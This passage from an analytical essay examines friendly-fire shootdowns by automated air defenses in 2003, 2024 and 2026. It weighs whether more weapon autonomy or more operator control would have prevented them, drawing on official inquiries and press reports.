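Tighter criteria are the other obvious improvement, and they required no new machine. McCarthy says that the battalion could have passed narrower limits to the battery by voice and that the crew could have entered them by hand. The battalion never sent them. It is hard to know whether narrower limits would have excluded ZG710, because the ministry gave no figures for Patriot's limits or for the Tornado's speed and angle of descent. The board called the generic criteria a contributory factor, which does not establish that criteria specific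 to Iraq would have saved the aircraft.

McCarthy warns against making the criteria too narrow, because Patriot would then miss real missiles. Criteria based on the known Iraqi threat also depend on accurate intelligence. A weapon that Iraq had modified or bought in secret might fall outside them, and the crew would see no warning symbol as it approached.

Even a correct classification would have protected the Tornado only under a suitable firing rule. If Patriot had displayed ZG710 as an unidentified aircraft, the exception for anti-radiation missiles would not have applied, and the crew would have needed permission from the Air Force to fire unless it had some other claim of self-defense. The Tornado might have landed while the crew was still seeking that permission. But Patriot displayed the aircraft as a missile, so the rules allowed the crew to fire immediately, and they would have allowed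 a machine under the same orders to do so too.

### How long the crew had

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. FlightGlobal says less than a minute, but it was reporting on the same inquiry, so its figure is not independent. Hawley says less than 10 seconds, but he mentions this in passing, in a sentence about the short time that crews have against ballistic missiles, and he doesn't say where the figure comes from. Still, his team had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system, so it would be unwise to dismiss his figure. The Cove adds that three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction, but its source is also unclear.

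The figures may measure different things. A minute could be the time available before a real missile would have come too close to stop. Ten seconds could be the time the operators took, or the time they had left after interrogating the track. This is a guess, since neither figure comes with a timeline. The ministry's figure is better supported because it comes from a formal inquiry with access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

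The time available matters to the case for a machine. With a minute, the crew could have watched the track for 20 or 30 seconds and still had time to fire. With less than 10 seconds, they could have done very little. Faster calculation would not have helped, because the crew needed to see a change in the Tornado's flight path to recognize the mistake, and a computer would have had to wait for the same change. At 450 knots, a plausible speed, a Tornado covers about 2.3 kilometers in 10 seconds, which may not be enough for a steady descent to start looking like anything else.

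### Could a machine have afforded to wait?

The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot's own software would probably have corrected the error by reclassifying ZG710 as the aircraft's flight path changed. A delay alone could therefore probably have saved the Tornado, even with a failed transponder, overly broad classification criteria and a battery that was cut off.

Arkin's point about self-protection is strong here. People who believe a missile is coming at them, and who are trained to engage early, are unlikely to wait and watch it. An unmanned battery could wait, since a hit would destroy only equipment. It would not need to be better than Patriot at telling aircraft from missiles, as long as it held fire at the risk of being hit, which no navy or army can reasonably ask of a crew.

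But the battery was there to protect others. A Patriot battery has only one radar, and its launchers are useless without it, though no one works inside the radar because the operators are in a separate van. This battery had stopped a ballistic missile a day earlier. If a real anti-radiation missile had destroyed its radar, the next ballistic missile might have reached Camp Doha unless a neighboring battery could intercept it.

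Waiting also takes time that the defense needs. FlightGlobal reports that Patriot destroyed the Tornado from a range of 25 kilometers. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound, or roughly 640 meters per second at that height, would cover this distance in about 40 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target. The battery might have been able to wait 10 seconds with little added risk, but a 30-second wait might have left it no chance to fire.

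The choice can be put as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the track is a real anti-radiation missile, *r* the chance that waiting reveals a friendly aircraft, and *d* the extra chance of losing the radar to a real missile because of the wait. Let *A* be the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *R* the harm of losing the radar, including the danger to the troops it protects. Waiting is then the better choice if

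(1 − *p*) × *r* × *A* > *p* × *d* × *R*.

With invented values of 80 percent for *r* and 30 percent for *d*, and a 10 percent chance that the missile is real, waiting is better unless losing the radar would be more than 24 times as bad as losing the aircraft. If the chance of a real missile is 90 percent, waiting is better only if losing the radar would be less than about a third as bad. The better choice therefore depends mostly on *p*, the chance that the missile is real. The crew based their estimate of *p* on a symbol that implied far more certainty than the criteria behind it could support. A machine that accepted the symbol as correct would have made the same bad estimate, however little weight it gave to being hit.

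The balance of risks probably favored a short wait before firing on ZG710, because the classification criteria were loose, the battery stood near a friendly air base, and coalition aircraft were flying home past it. Patriot radars did face some danger in the war, but the attack FlightGlobal describes came from a US Air Force F-16, which fired on a Patriot radar on 25 March after a Patriot system had targeted that aircraft.

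If a short wait was right, the Army could also have ordered its human crews to hold fire for 15 seconds and check the classification again. Such an order needs no new technology, and the operators would have had a reason to obey it if their training had covered false alarms. Arkin could answer that a machine would follow the order even when frightened people might not. That is a fair point, but it applies only to a machine programmed to wait. Patriot's doctrine favored speed, and an unmanned battery built to the same doctrine would have fired just as quickly.

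Arkin's later, stricter position, that robots have no inherent right of self-defense, would have protected ZG710 more reliably. A machine would have needed the Air Force's permission to fire, and the relay for requesting it was probably too slow, so the Tornado would have had time to land. The same rule would have left the radar exposed to any real anti-radiation missile.

The Air Force tried something like this with human crews. After the F/A-18 shootdown in April, it barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that phase of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, which was lucky for the troops the units were protecting.

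## The Navy F/A-18 shot down by Patriot missiles, April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look at a target before the system fired. Ten days later, an officer ordered the launchers switched to ready, apparently without realizing that a battery would then fire by itself. Two interceptors were fired at what the crews took for an Iraqi ballistic missile, which according to Hawley did not exist. The interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot.

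### The official account

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18C, with another F/A-18 nearby. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). He was near Karbala, where the Army's 3rd Infantry Division was driving north toward Baghdad, protected by Patriot crews. Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist embedded with one of the Patriot battalions, reports in *Blue On Blue* that intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

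US Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the Information and Coordination Central, the battalion's command post. The staff there also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected an apparent missile, and its crew decided that they and the troops they were defending were the target. Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

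According to the summary quoted in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post then "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors launched. The Post writes instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The difference matters because an officer can order a battery to launch status without meaning it to launch. Central Command also said the soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not say how.

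White radioed that he could see the launches, which looked like two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. Navy officials told his father that White tried to evade the missiles but that they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. The other F/A-18 returned safely to the carrier.

Central Command did not explain why two batteries had detected a missile, and it did not mention Patriot's automatic mode in the passages that the two news organizations quote. The information on both points comes from other people.

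### How an order to get ready fired the missiles

Hawley gives the fullest explanation of the launch. He was not on the official inquiry, but he worked on the Army's later study of the human factors in both shootdowns and spoke with the officer who had led the Army's investigation. In his account, the error happened in this order:

1. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.
2. The launchers were on standby.
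3. A ballistic missile track appeared.
4. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare.
5. The computer already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. Riggs had published much the same sequence in February 2004, citing unnamed Army sources who said the order in effect "cocked the gun" for an automated launch of two missiles. Riggs and Hawley may have shared some sources, so their accounts are not necessarily independent, but both fit Central Command's phrase about launch status.

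This was certainly a human error, as the argument for autonomy requires, but it was an error about the automation itself. The director misunderstood what Patriot would do when the launchers came up. In semi-automatic mode, the system would have waited for an operator to authorize each shot, and his order would have done only what he intended.

A fully automatic Patriot would also have removed the risk of a crew misunderstanding its settings. But it would have kept its launchers ready and fired as soon as it had classified the track, some seconds before the director spoke. The standby order had prevented this, and people had added that precaution because they no longer fully trusted the machine.

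It is less clear that the misunderstanding caused White's death. Everyone involved believed the missile was real, and by Riggs's account the command post thought it was seconds from impact. If the order had only readied the launchers, the director might well have given the order to fire a moment later. The extra seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to check the track. A crew could press a tab to see track amplification data, which would show whether an object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the interceptors launched before anyone had looked at this data.

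A modest change to the controls could have guarded against the director's mistake. Before any launcher came to ready in automatic mode, the computer could have listed the tracks it was about to attack and prompted for confirmation. This warning would not have required the computer to tell aircraft from missiles.

### A missile track without a missile

According to Central Command, the operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley instead writes that the system reported a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference among radars, and that White happened to be nearby. The classification was wrong in both accounts, but in Hawley's the detection was wrong too, because the radar had reported an object where there was none.

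Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of Patriot, has proposed a mechanism that could connect the two. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two Patriot radars of the same type, working in the same mode and watching the same aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing its own echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from an object at a distance of *ct*/2. If a pulse from another radar also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the receiver a little later, the receiver can take it for its own echo from something farther away. The "ghost" then appears beyond the aircraft by

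(*c* × Δ*t* + Δ*R*) / 2,

where Δ*t* is how much later the other radar sent its pulse and Δ*R* is how much farther that radar is from the aircraft. Postol's example has the stray pulse arriving a tenth of a millisecond late. Light covers 30 kilometers in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometers behind the aircraft.

Because the radar points upward, a point farther along its line of sight is higher. It also moves across the sky faster, just as the far end of a turning stick moves faster than the middle. Postol argues that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile. He compares it with Iraq's short-range missiles, such as the Al-Samoud.

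Postol calls this an informed guess. He had no recordings from the engagement, and none may exist. Riggs reports that every electronic data recorder in the battalion was out of order. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org supports the general idea, saying the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) is also consistent with it. It lists remedies that include software for better "correlation" of airborne objects, which means working out which reports from different radars belong to the same object. But the Army did not say that poor correlation had killed White.

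One of Riggs's stories is harder to reconcile with Postol's theory. He writes that another battery of the same battalion, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18's label change on its screen from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The crew had an order to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If the data revealed the error, the track was not moving like a ballistic missile. That would suggest an aircraft with the wrong label more than one of Postol's ghosts. But the label may instead have disappeared while the officers were waiting.

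### How the interceptors found White

The false track was dangerous because the interceptors fired at it could home in on a real aircraft. They were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys a target by colliding with it, and each carried its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight. In Hawley's account, the missile searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and "found" the F/A-18.

Postol's geometry would make this less of a coincidence. His ghost lies behind the aircraft on the same line of sight, so an interceptor fired from near the radar toward the ghost would start out roughly toward the aircraft. Postol, however, blames the seeker. He told MIT Technology Review that an interceptor should search only a limited area, and that something must be wrong if it locks onto an object whose path is far from its intended target's. He says this happened in both shootdowns. The British inquiry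 gives little support to that claim for the Tornado, because it found that Patriot had tracked the Tornado itself and misclassified it.

In White's case, though, the strongest argument that more capable autonomy would have helped may concern the seeker. No operator could take part in the seeker's selection of a target. If it had compared the object in front of it with the track it was sent to destroy, and rejected anything moving at less than half the expected speed, the interceptors might have flown past the F/A-18 and hit nothing. This check would not require better judgment about whether to fire. But a stricter seeker would also reject some genuine targets, because the ground radar's estimate of a real missile's position and speed is never exact, and a warhead can slow down or break up as it falls. And if Central Command's version is right, the seeker made no mistake, because it hit the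 object that the batteries had been tracking.

### Other false tracks that spring

Patriot crews had been seeing false missile tracks on their screens since before the invasion. Riggs's team was in his battalion's operations center in Kuwait when the screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the reporters they had almost shot down a Navy F/A-18. The team also saw the battalion's commander demand an explanation from a Raytheon representative and heard the company's trainer say he could not reproduce the false tracks for crews to practice on.

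A battery in Jordan had also encountered the problem. Pike found an internal Army briefing on lessons from the war, which someone had put on a public website by mistake. According to the passages Riggs quotes from it, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about the Jordanian battery's experience, and doing so could have minimized the problem.

The day after White's death, Riggs's sources said, the forward battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its command post and so had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. The tracks were thought to be friendly aircraft.

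These stories matter to the comparison between crews and machines because they are a rare record of people who waited and were right. A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would have fired at some or all of those 15 tracks unless someone stopped it. The stories vary in quality, however. Riggs's team witnessed the false alarms in Kuwait, but had left the forward battery before White's death and relied on unnamed sources for everything after that. Riggs is also unreliable about the Tornado, which he wrongly describes as a ballistic missile on Patriot's screens in one place and as a cruise missile in another.

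Patriot had also targeted friendly forces in earlier exercises. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a US Joint Forces Command spokesperson, who said that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000 and that an exercise in April 2002 included simulated engagements of friendly forces. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery responded to a false alarm by firing two missiles when there was no Iraqi missile. At the time, this was considered the first interception of a ballistic missile in combat.

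In the other friendly-fire incident of the 2003 campaign, on 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. (FlightGlobal gives the date as 25 March, which appears to be the day of the announcement.) Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot did the right thing and may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

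StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds, without giving a source, that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the battery that locked on to the F-16 was close to fully autonomous, but an unsourced claim is weak evidence. The lock-on itself is also weaker evidence than the tracks in Kuwait, because no public finding shows how the computer had classified the F-16 or whether the battery would have fired.

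### What a comparison of radars would have shown

A capable machine could have prevented White's death only if the data contained evidence that the missile was false. IFF would not have supplied that evidence. None of the accounts suggests that White's transponder had failed, and in Hawley's version it could have been working perfectly, because a nonexistent missile cannot answer an interrogation. A correct reply from the F/A-18 would have identified the aircraft as friendly but left the supposed missile on the screen beside it.

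In a sense, the battalion made the obvious check of consulting a second radar. Two batteries reported a missile, and their agreement persuaded everyone. But agreement is much weaker evidence when the same thing can fool both radars. Suppose the first report leaves an even chance that the missile is real, and that a second radar is certain to detect a real one. If the second radar would independently produce a matching false track only one time in 20, its report raises the probability to about 95 percent. If whatever fooled the first radar also fools the second nine times out of ten, the probability rises only to about 53 percent.

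A program designed to treat the batteries' reports as independent would have made the same error sooner. The human error resembles scenario fulfillment, since each new report reinforced what people already believed. But if the radars themselves were producing the false tracks, the operators were drawing a fairly reasonable conclusion from reports that nobody had told them were connected.

If Postol's theory is right, which nobody has confirmed, better software might have connected the false missile tracks to White's F/A-18. Each radar would have placed its ghost along its own line of sight to the aircraft. Two batteries in different directions from the aircraft would therefore have put the "same" missile in two different places, and their lines of sight would have crossed at the F/A-18. Pike told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track. A program that compared exact positions,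 and did not merge tracks that were kilometers apart, could have warned the command post that the batteries' tracks did not match. This would count as more capable autonomy, since the batteries were already sending their tracks to the command post.

A different kind of sensor would have been a more dependable check. Airborne radar aircraft were following friendly flights over Iraq, and one of them could have shown an F/A-18 near Karbala on its way home, with no missile behind it. Satellites might have shown that no missile had been launched. The battalion would have needed a network connection to get this information within seconds, and the Army's remedies after the war included a satellite radio connecting battalion command posts with higher headquarters. With that connection, the director could have learned of the mistake as easily as a computer could. A computer would have been faster,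 which would have had some value because the people involved thought they had only seconds left.

Even the best check would have prevented the shootdown only if it had led to a decision not to fire. A better machine would have needed a rule for tracks that looked like missiles but lacked confirmation. Waiting was more dangerous here than it had been for the Tornado, because the crews were protecting both radar equipment and a division that expected chemical attack, and a real missile could have killed a great many soldiers. Commanders chose not to leave this trade-off to the software. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that after White's death they barred Patriot crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode.

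### The dispute over blame

A week after the shootdown, a Senate panel asked Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, whether human or mechanical error had caused Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. "I think it may be both," he answered, and asked the senators to wait for the investigations.

The Army's board of inquiry later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not terminating the engagement after the launch, when it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, that the Army overestimated Patriot's reliability, and that the crews probably never knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. The recommendation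 seems not to have been followed, since a spokeswoman said when Central Command released its summary that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

Hawley is persuasive about the moments after launch. If White's father was told correctly, the interceptors reached White less than 10 seconds after he saw them. In that time the director would have had to notice that a battery had fired when he had not intended it to, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and order the interceptors destroyed while he believed a missile was about to hit his own soldiers. The officers who spared the second F/A-18 checked their data first, but they were much farther from the supposed danger. The director's actions before launch are harder to defend. He was in charge of the batteries and should have known which mode they were in. Central Command also found that soldiers had broken the procedures for reaching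 launch status, a finding Hawley does not discuss.

White's father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible. He was angrier at the Army, which he told Riggs had failed to warn pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

White's widow sued Raytheon, alleging that Patriot had misidentified American aircraft as missiles "with alarming frequency" and that the company knew it (Fox News, *Widow of Navy Pilot Sues Raytheon Over Husband's Death During Iraq Invasion*). A Raytheon executive replied in a court filing that Army officials had also known the system had difficulty telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and had deployed it anyway because they thought the troops needed protection (Kerber 2007, *Raytheon Says Army Aware of Patriot Missile's Flaws*). Both sides had a stake in the lawsuit, and difficulty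 telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones is a different defect from reporting an aircraft as a missile. But the briefing about Jordan, which the Army had not meant to publish, shows that people in the Army knew about false missile tracks before the invasion.

A machine in the director's place would have had to recognize that the track was false, since that was the only reason to abort the engagement. Patriot's computers had classified that track as a ballistic missile and fired on it. The board's criticism of the director, which makes the last failure in the chain a human one, is therefore weak support for more autonomy.

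## Friendly fighters shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

In 2003 the Tornado failed to answer a Patriot battery's Mode 4 query. The US military has since adopted the newer encrypted Mode 5, and its ships and aircraft also report their positions and identities to one another over data links. Even so, on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The ship had the newer identification equipment, but much of it was working badly. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es, and neither the US nor the Kuwaiti government appears to have explained publicly why.

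### Two missiles in about a minute

The Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, directed air defense for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Hours earlier the group had made its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, who retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

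The first F/A-18F had been refueling other aircraft and was coming in to land on the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the jet's two crew members saw a missile rise from the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers picked both of them up.

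A second F/A-18F was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile curving toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, but waited one more second. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it, and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

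The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Patriot's software had made a similar mistake with the Tornado, but here people seem to have made it.

### What the cruiser's systems failed to show

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with large parts blacked out. According to the passages that reporters quote, the ship's means of identifying aircraft had been failing for weeks.

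The IFF intermittently displayed out-of-date returns, failed to display Mode 5 replies, and gave replies that did not match the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) says the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but does not name the account that figure comes from.

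The crew could also have recognized the jets through Link 16, the data link that American ships and aircraft use to share tactical information. An aircraft on the link broadcasts its own position and identity, so a ship can identify it without sending a query. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the link had deteriorated over several weeks, went down for about three hours that evening, and came back roughly two hours before the shots.

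Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew also had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the ship fired. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead, was having trouble with its radar.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then cut back its radar for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, someone labeled the jet an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer says the ship's software also tended to delay Mode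 5 replies and Link 16 identity messages, and that nobody had warned the crew about these faults. He adds that CEC was not working at all.

The published findings support part of this. Investigators recorded that Mode 5 displays were missing, and a Navy officer told reporters that the problem of connecting IFF with other systems was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis since the shootdown.

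Eyer also writes that the ship's missile system automatically interrogates the target before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. This safeguard is a simple version of a machine that can veto a human's shot, but it stopped neither missile. If Eyer is right about the software, the veto failed because it relied on the same IFF replies that were failing to reach the crew. Designers could not fix this by having the system block every shot at a target that doesn't reply, because real cruise missiles never reply.

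Mode 5 therefore did not remove the problem seen in 2003. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, while the known IFF faults in 2024 were aboard the interrogating ship. Better encryption makes a reply harder to fake, but it doesn't help if the reply is lost between the antenna and the screen.

### What the people missed

A new watch had just taken over in the Combat Information Center, the room from which the crew fought the ship. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators said these operators and others had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning.

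That belief changed what a blank display meant. Suppose an operator initially thinks a contact has a 10 percent chance of being a missile. If a friendly jet's reply fails to appear only 2 percent of the time, a blank display raises that chance to about 85 percent. If replies fail to appear half the time, it raises the chance to only about 18 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a crew could have reasoned sensibly and still been badly wrong, because nobody had told them how often the display failed.

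The crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were in the air. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors about it. When the two jets approached, observers aboard the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.

The Gettysburg and the carrier had practiced little together. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. A planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The crew may also have been new to some of the equipment. California Insider's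 *Cruiser Crew Using New Systems for First Time Likely Launched Friendly Fire* reports that a nine-year modernization ended only three months before the ship deployed, though the Navy's published summary doesn't mention this as a cause.

Less is public about how tired the crew was. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online says the investigators thought fatigue might have played a role. They also wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand events, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Neither account says how long the operators had been awake, so fatigue is only a possible cause.

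People outside the cruiser could have stopped the engagement. Eyer writes that someone broadcast on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. At about the time of the first shot, the strike group's legal officer noticed blue (friendly) tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the group commander still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

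The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human and organizational causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people did not press their doubts hard enough. The Aviationist goes further and says no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The investigators' own words, quoted by TWZ, are better evidence. They listed the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 equipment among the circumstances that made the captain's decision to fire wrong, because he could have understood the problems and compensated for them.

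### Would a machine have held fire over the Red Sea?

The finding against the captain makes this a better case for autonomy than either shootdown of 2003. The investigators judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they found failings at every level of the crew. Hawley's complaint about hindsight partly applies, since investigators had months to assemble what the captain had to work out during an attack. But a computer would have avoided some of these failings, because it doesn't get tired and wouldn't lose the record of a fault when the watch changed.

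Breaking Defense also reports that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is automation bias. A program that trusted every blank IFF display would make the same mistake more consistently than people do. To avoid it, the program would have to test its own inputs. It could, for example, keep interrogating aircraft already known to be friendly, such as the Hawkeye overhead. If they stopped answering, the fault would most likely be in the ship's own equipment, and a warning on the main screens could have alerted the new watch to the problem, which the old watch had not mentioned. This automation would have been useful even with a captain making every decision to fire.

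It is less certain that a machine aboard the Gettysburg would have had enough information. The investigators wrote that watchstanders *across the strike group* had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. That includes people on the carrier who knew the jets were coming back, but a computer on the cruiser would have had only the information sent to it. A program that compared the two ships' displays might have detected that one showed a friend where the other showed a missile. But it would have needed a reliable link between the ships, and the blue tracks may have appeared too late to prevent the first shot.

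If Eyer is right, the cruiser's computers had already received the jet's identity, but faulty software kept it from the crew. An autonomous weapon using the same software would have had the same problem. With the software repaired, the crew would also have seen the identification and might not have fired.

The firing rule would have been another obstacle. Eyer says that with the group under attack, the ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". A machine following that order would have fired at a jet it could not identify. It might also have fired at the third jet, which the crew targeted but spared. Without knowing why the crew held back, it is hard to say whether good judgment or luck saved that jet.

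In February 2024, during the same campaign, a German warship mistakenly fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but the missiles failed to reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to the Business Insider article.

### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

The Kuwaiti shootdown happened at about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington). Iran was attacking Kuwait with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones in response to a joint American and Israeli campaign. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the three F-15Es. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

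Many people took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each jet. According to the Journal's account, as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026), an Iranian drone had just killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the F-15Es flying toward them. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* reports that the Journal relied on three people familiar with early findings and that Reuters could not confirm what they said.

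Videos of the falling jets give this account some support. Infostart's *Iráni háború* (2026), citing TWZ, says they show missing tail sections and burning engines. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* says this damage looks more like that of a small missile fired from behind than of a large one fired from the ground. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American crews might have had no warning, because such weapons don't need radar. The Journal's report is also consistent with Central Command's statement, since a fighter on patrol against drones is part of a country's air defenses.

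New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) instead claimed that a "general consensus" blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but offered no evidence for it. The magazine pointed out that an F-15 looks quite different from a ballistic missile on radar, which makes a Patriot error hard to explain. But Patriot batteries made such errors in 2003, so the radar difference doesn't rule one out.

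Later reports confirm that the three jets were lost to friendly fire but do not establish the cause. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also listed all three as friendly-fire losses. The Army investigation covered in ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) concerned a separate event, the deadly Iranian attack on an American base in Kuwait on 1 March.

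It is also unclear whether identification equipment failed. Aktuálně.cz reported that investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the F-15Es' planned routes and whether the two sides could communicate. If each jet's transponder had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 times. So if none of the F-15Es answered, a shared cause, such as jamming, the wrong codes or a fault in the Kuwaiti interrogator, is more likely than three separate failures. The jets may also have answered correctly, or nobody may have interrogated them.

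If a pilot did fire by mistake, the incident supports Arkin's argument more than a Patriot misclassification would, because the error would have been made by a frightened person expecting an attack, and Arkin's machine would have no fear. But a controller on the ground might have told the pilot that the jets were hostile, and a machine given the same information could have fired too. Nobody has published what the Kuwaiti sensors showed or what rules the pilot was following, so we can't tell whether a machine would have identified the jets correctly or held fire.

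If a Patriot battery was responsible, errors by its classification software or its crew would be obvious possible causes. New Lines treats the shootdown as a warning about AI but concedes that the public may never learn whether software, people or both were at fault. Until an investigation establishes the cause, the loss of the F-15Es is not evidence for or against letting machines decide when to fire.

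## Whether the remedy is more automation or more operator control

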